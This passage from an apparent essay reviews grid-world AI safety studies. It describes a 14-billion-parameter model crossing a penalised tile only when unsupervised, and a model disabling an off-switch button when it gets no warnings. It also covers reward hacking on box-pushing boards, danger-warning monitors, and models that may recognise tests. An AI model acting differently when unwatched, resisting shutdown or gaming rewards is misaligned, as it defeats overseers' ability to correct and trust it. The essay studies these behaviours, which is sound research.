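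The reported averages fit this calculation. In two of three training runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, so it probably crossed the tile in nearly every run. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. An agent that always crosses can average an observed reward of at most 32, so this model must have gone round the tile in most supervised runs while crossing it in the others. Only this model, the largest, clearly showed the behaviour the board was designed to detect.

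Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes to the training, but the gap remained. They gave credit to individual moves instead of whole runs, asked the model to explore, and extended its record of past moves from 2 to 10. They also added a bonus for varied output, which had almost no effect when small and made the model incoherent when large. None of these changes made crossing the unsupervised tile less rewarding.

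On a board where the agent must cross an island without entering the water, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. They seem to have treated the water as the goal, since both end the run. Ending the run early also avoided further penalties of 1 per move, so GRPO reinforced the mistake. The agent on the 4 by 3 board heads for the pit for a similar reason when the penalty per move is high enough. On the island board, however, the goal was worth reaching, but the smaller models hadn't found it. In one training run, the largest model found it and scored about 45.

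### Learning rules from warnings

If a reward leaves out a danger, the agent needs another source of information about it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, from April 2026, tests how little information is enough. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five of the 2017 boards, with prompts that describe the layout and how the actions work.

The model plans a whole run at once. It then receives the observed reward and a list of any steps that triggered a danger warning. The warning includes no information about what was wrong or how serious it was. After three runs, the model writes rules in plain English for its next attempts, and the process repeats for three rounds.

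On the off-switch board, Claude took the 12-move route through the button when it had no warnings, as the earlier calculation showed an expected utility maximiser would. With warnings, Claude took the direct route. On a board where pushing a box into a corner can't be undone, both models learned to push it sideways, which typically lowered the observed reward from 45 to 43 but raised the hidden score from 35 to 43.

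The absent-supervisor results were less consistent. Gemini reached a hidden score of 41 in every repetition. The paper's text gives the same score for Claude, but its results table gives a median of 25 and a range of 17 to 41.

The paper also claims that reflecting on reward alone encourages reward hacking. Its main example is the boat race, where Claude without warnings went from completing laps to moving in the wrong direction. But Claude's observed reward fell from 10 to −5, and its hidden score fell from 20 to −10. This shows that reflection can be harmful, but it doesn't show that Claude gave up safety for reward. The box-pushing results are better evidence, because there the models earned more observed reward by doing something the hidden score penalised.

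False alarms lowered the hidden scores modestly on average, by 15 per cent when half of the harmless steps also triggered warnings. The exception was the absent-supervisor board, where the score fell by 59 per cent when a fifth of harmless steps triggered warnings.

All this assumes a monitor that catches every dangerous step immediately. A designer who could build one might be able to write the rules directly, but the paper argues that recognising a dangerous action is easier than explaining what makes it dangerous. For instance, a reviewer may see that a box is stuck without working out which sides are safe to push it from. This argument is weaker for the off switch, where the monitor simply gives a warning whenever the agent steps on the button.

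### Predicting, sampling and searching

To plan when actions are unreliable, a model has to predict what each move does and how often it fails. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models as World Models*, tested these abilities separately on a 5 by 5 grid, using models from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma families. They asked each model for the result of every move in every cell, which made 100 cases. The largest models did very well when the prompt stated the rules in detail. They made more mistakes when the prompt gave less detail, particularly at the edges of the grid, where they sometimes predicted that a move would be blocked when it should have succeeded.

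The models were less reliable at producing random events. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to output 1 with probability 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9 and 0 otherwise, both tended to output 1 too often, although GPT-4 came closer to the requested odds. This could matter at (3,1), where a planner that learned from simulated moves with too few slips would choose Up instead of Left. A model would avoid this error if it calculated with the stated probability or ran a program to draw random numbers.

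When the prompt gave the location of the reward, the GPT and Gemini models walked to it without training. None could reliably search all 25 cells within the 50-move limit when the location was random and hidden. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, found that the models often revisited cells, even when the prompt told them to use their record of past positions.

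That paper also tested the models on slot machines with unknown odds. GPT-4 did about as well as standard methods when the best machine paid out at least 40 percentage points more often than the next best, but struggled when the difference was 20 points. Models explored more effectively when told to maximise reward by "finding out" which machine was best than when told to do so by pulling the best one.

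### Boards with several needs

Most of these boards have one goal and one or two penalties. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that the 2017 set oversimplifies by leaving out objectives that people and businesses have to balance. The project, which began in 2024, adds eight main boards. On some, the agent loses points for eating too much as well as too little, and food can't make up for a lack of water. On others, food grows back more slowly as it runs out, or the agent gains points for letting another agent reach a resource.

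An expected utility maximiser can handle such objectives if its utility function has the right shape. Suppose an agent can collect either 9 gold coins and 1 silver coin, or 5 of each. Both options total 10 coins. If utility is the sum of the square roots of the two counts, the first option is worth √9 + √1 = 4 and the second is worth √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, so the agent prefers the second. The state must also include how much the agent has already eaten or collected.

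Pihlakas also randomises the layouts and uses different ones for training and testing. An agent that has only memorised a route will therefore fail.

### Newer models on ARC-AGI-3

The models in these studies are old or small by the standards of late 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, more than a year after GPT-5-mini. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based grid games, show how much models improved at unfamiliar games during 2026.

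Players of ARC-AGI-3 aren't told the rules or the goal of its games, so they have to work them out by acting. The score for each level is (human moves / AI moves)², capped at 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that takes 100 moves where a person needed 10 gets 1 per cent for that level.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
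| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's revised scores, and the July figure from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September score on its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The December score, also on that harness, comes from Faisal's (2026) news report in *ARC Prize 2026*.

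The harness has a large effect on a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent when the official software discarded its reasoning after each move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Faisal gives 70.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness and 100 per cent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves. The language models that failed to search a 5 by 5 grid might therefore have done better with other software.

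These results make it unsafe to assume that current models would still misread simple boards or get lost on them, but they are not evidence about how those models weigh risks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' caution that the games are closed and deterministic. So a player that knows the rules never has to weigh delay against the chance of disaster, as in the GPT-OSS-20B experiments.

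### The case against toy boards

The designer of a grid world has already settled some of the hardest parts of a real decision by choosing what counts as a state, listing the four actions and deciding when the run ends. A software agent that can write any command has far more ways to cause harm, and nobody gives it a complete list of them. Researchers who use grids can reply that this simplicity lets them calculate the right answer, and that an agent unable to handle four moves should not be trusted with more.

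This reply works better for the learning programs of 2017 than for language models. Those programs learned each board from scratch, so simple boards were easier for them than complicated ones. A language model is trained on a great deal of ordinary text and code, and may find a diagram made of letters harder than a realistic task. GPT-5-mini's mistake about the lava is a reason to distrust it with text maps, but only weak evidence that it would ignore a written safety rule.

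A model may also recognise the test. The 2017 boards have been public for years and their layouts never change, so a model's training data could include descriptions of them and of the behaviour researchers consider safe. Leaving the board's purpose out of the prompt helps only partly, because the model could still recognise the arrangement of letters. Changing the letters and moving the tiles would be a better safeguard. If changing only the letters changed a model's behaviour, that would show that the original result depended on how the board looked.

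The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that behaviour on these boards predicts behaviour elsewhere. Çağatan and Zhao describe transfer to agents that use tools or write code as an important next step. The study of danger warnings comes closer, because it repeated its method on five written scenarios, including a database migration and a compliance review. Both models avoided all warnings by the second round. But they learned new rules from new warnings in each scenario, so although the method transferred, the study did not test whether rules learned on the grids would too.

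Results from interactive games call for caution. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with software written for it, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Claude Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

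A direct test of transfer would pair each board with a realistic task that has the same probabilities and payoffs. For example, a board with a short route past a pit and a longer safe route could be paired with a task where a coding agent chooses between a quick update that sometimes destroys data and a slower one that makes a backup first. If the models that took too much risk on the board also skipped the backup too often, the board would be an easy way to predict the more dangerous mistake.
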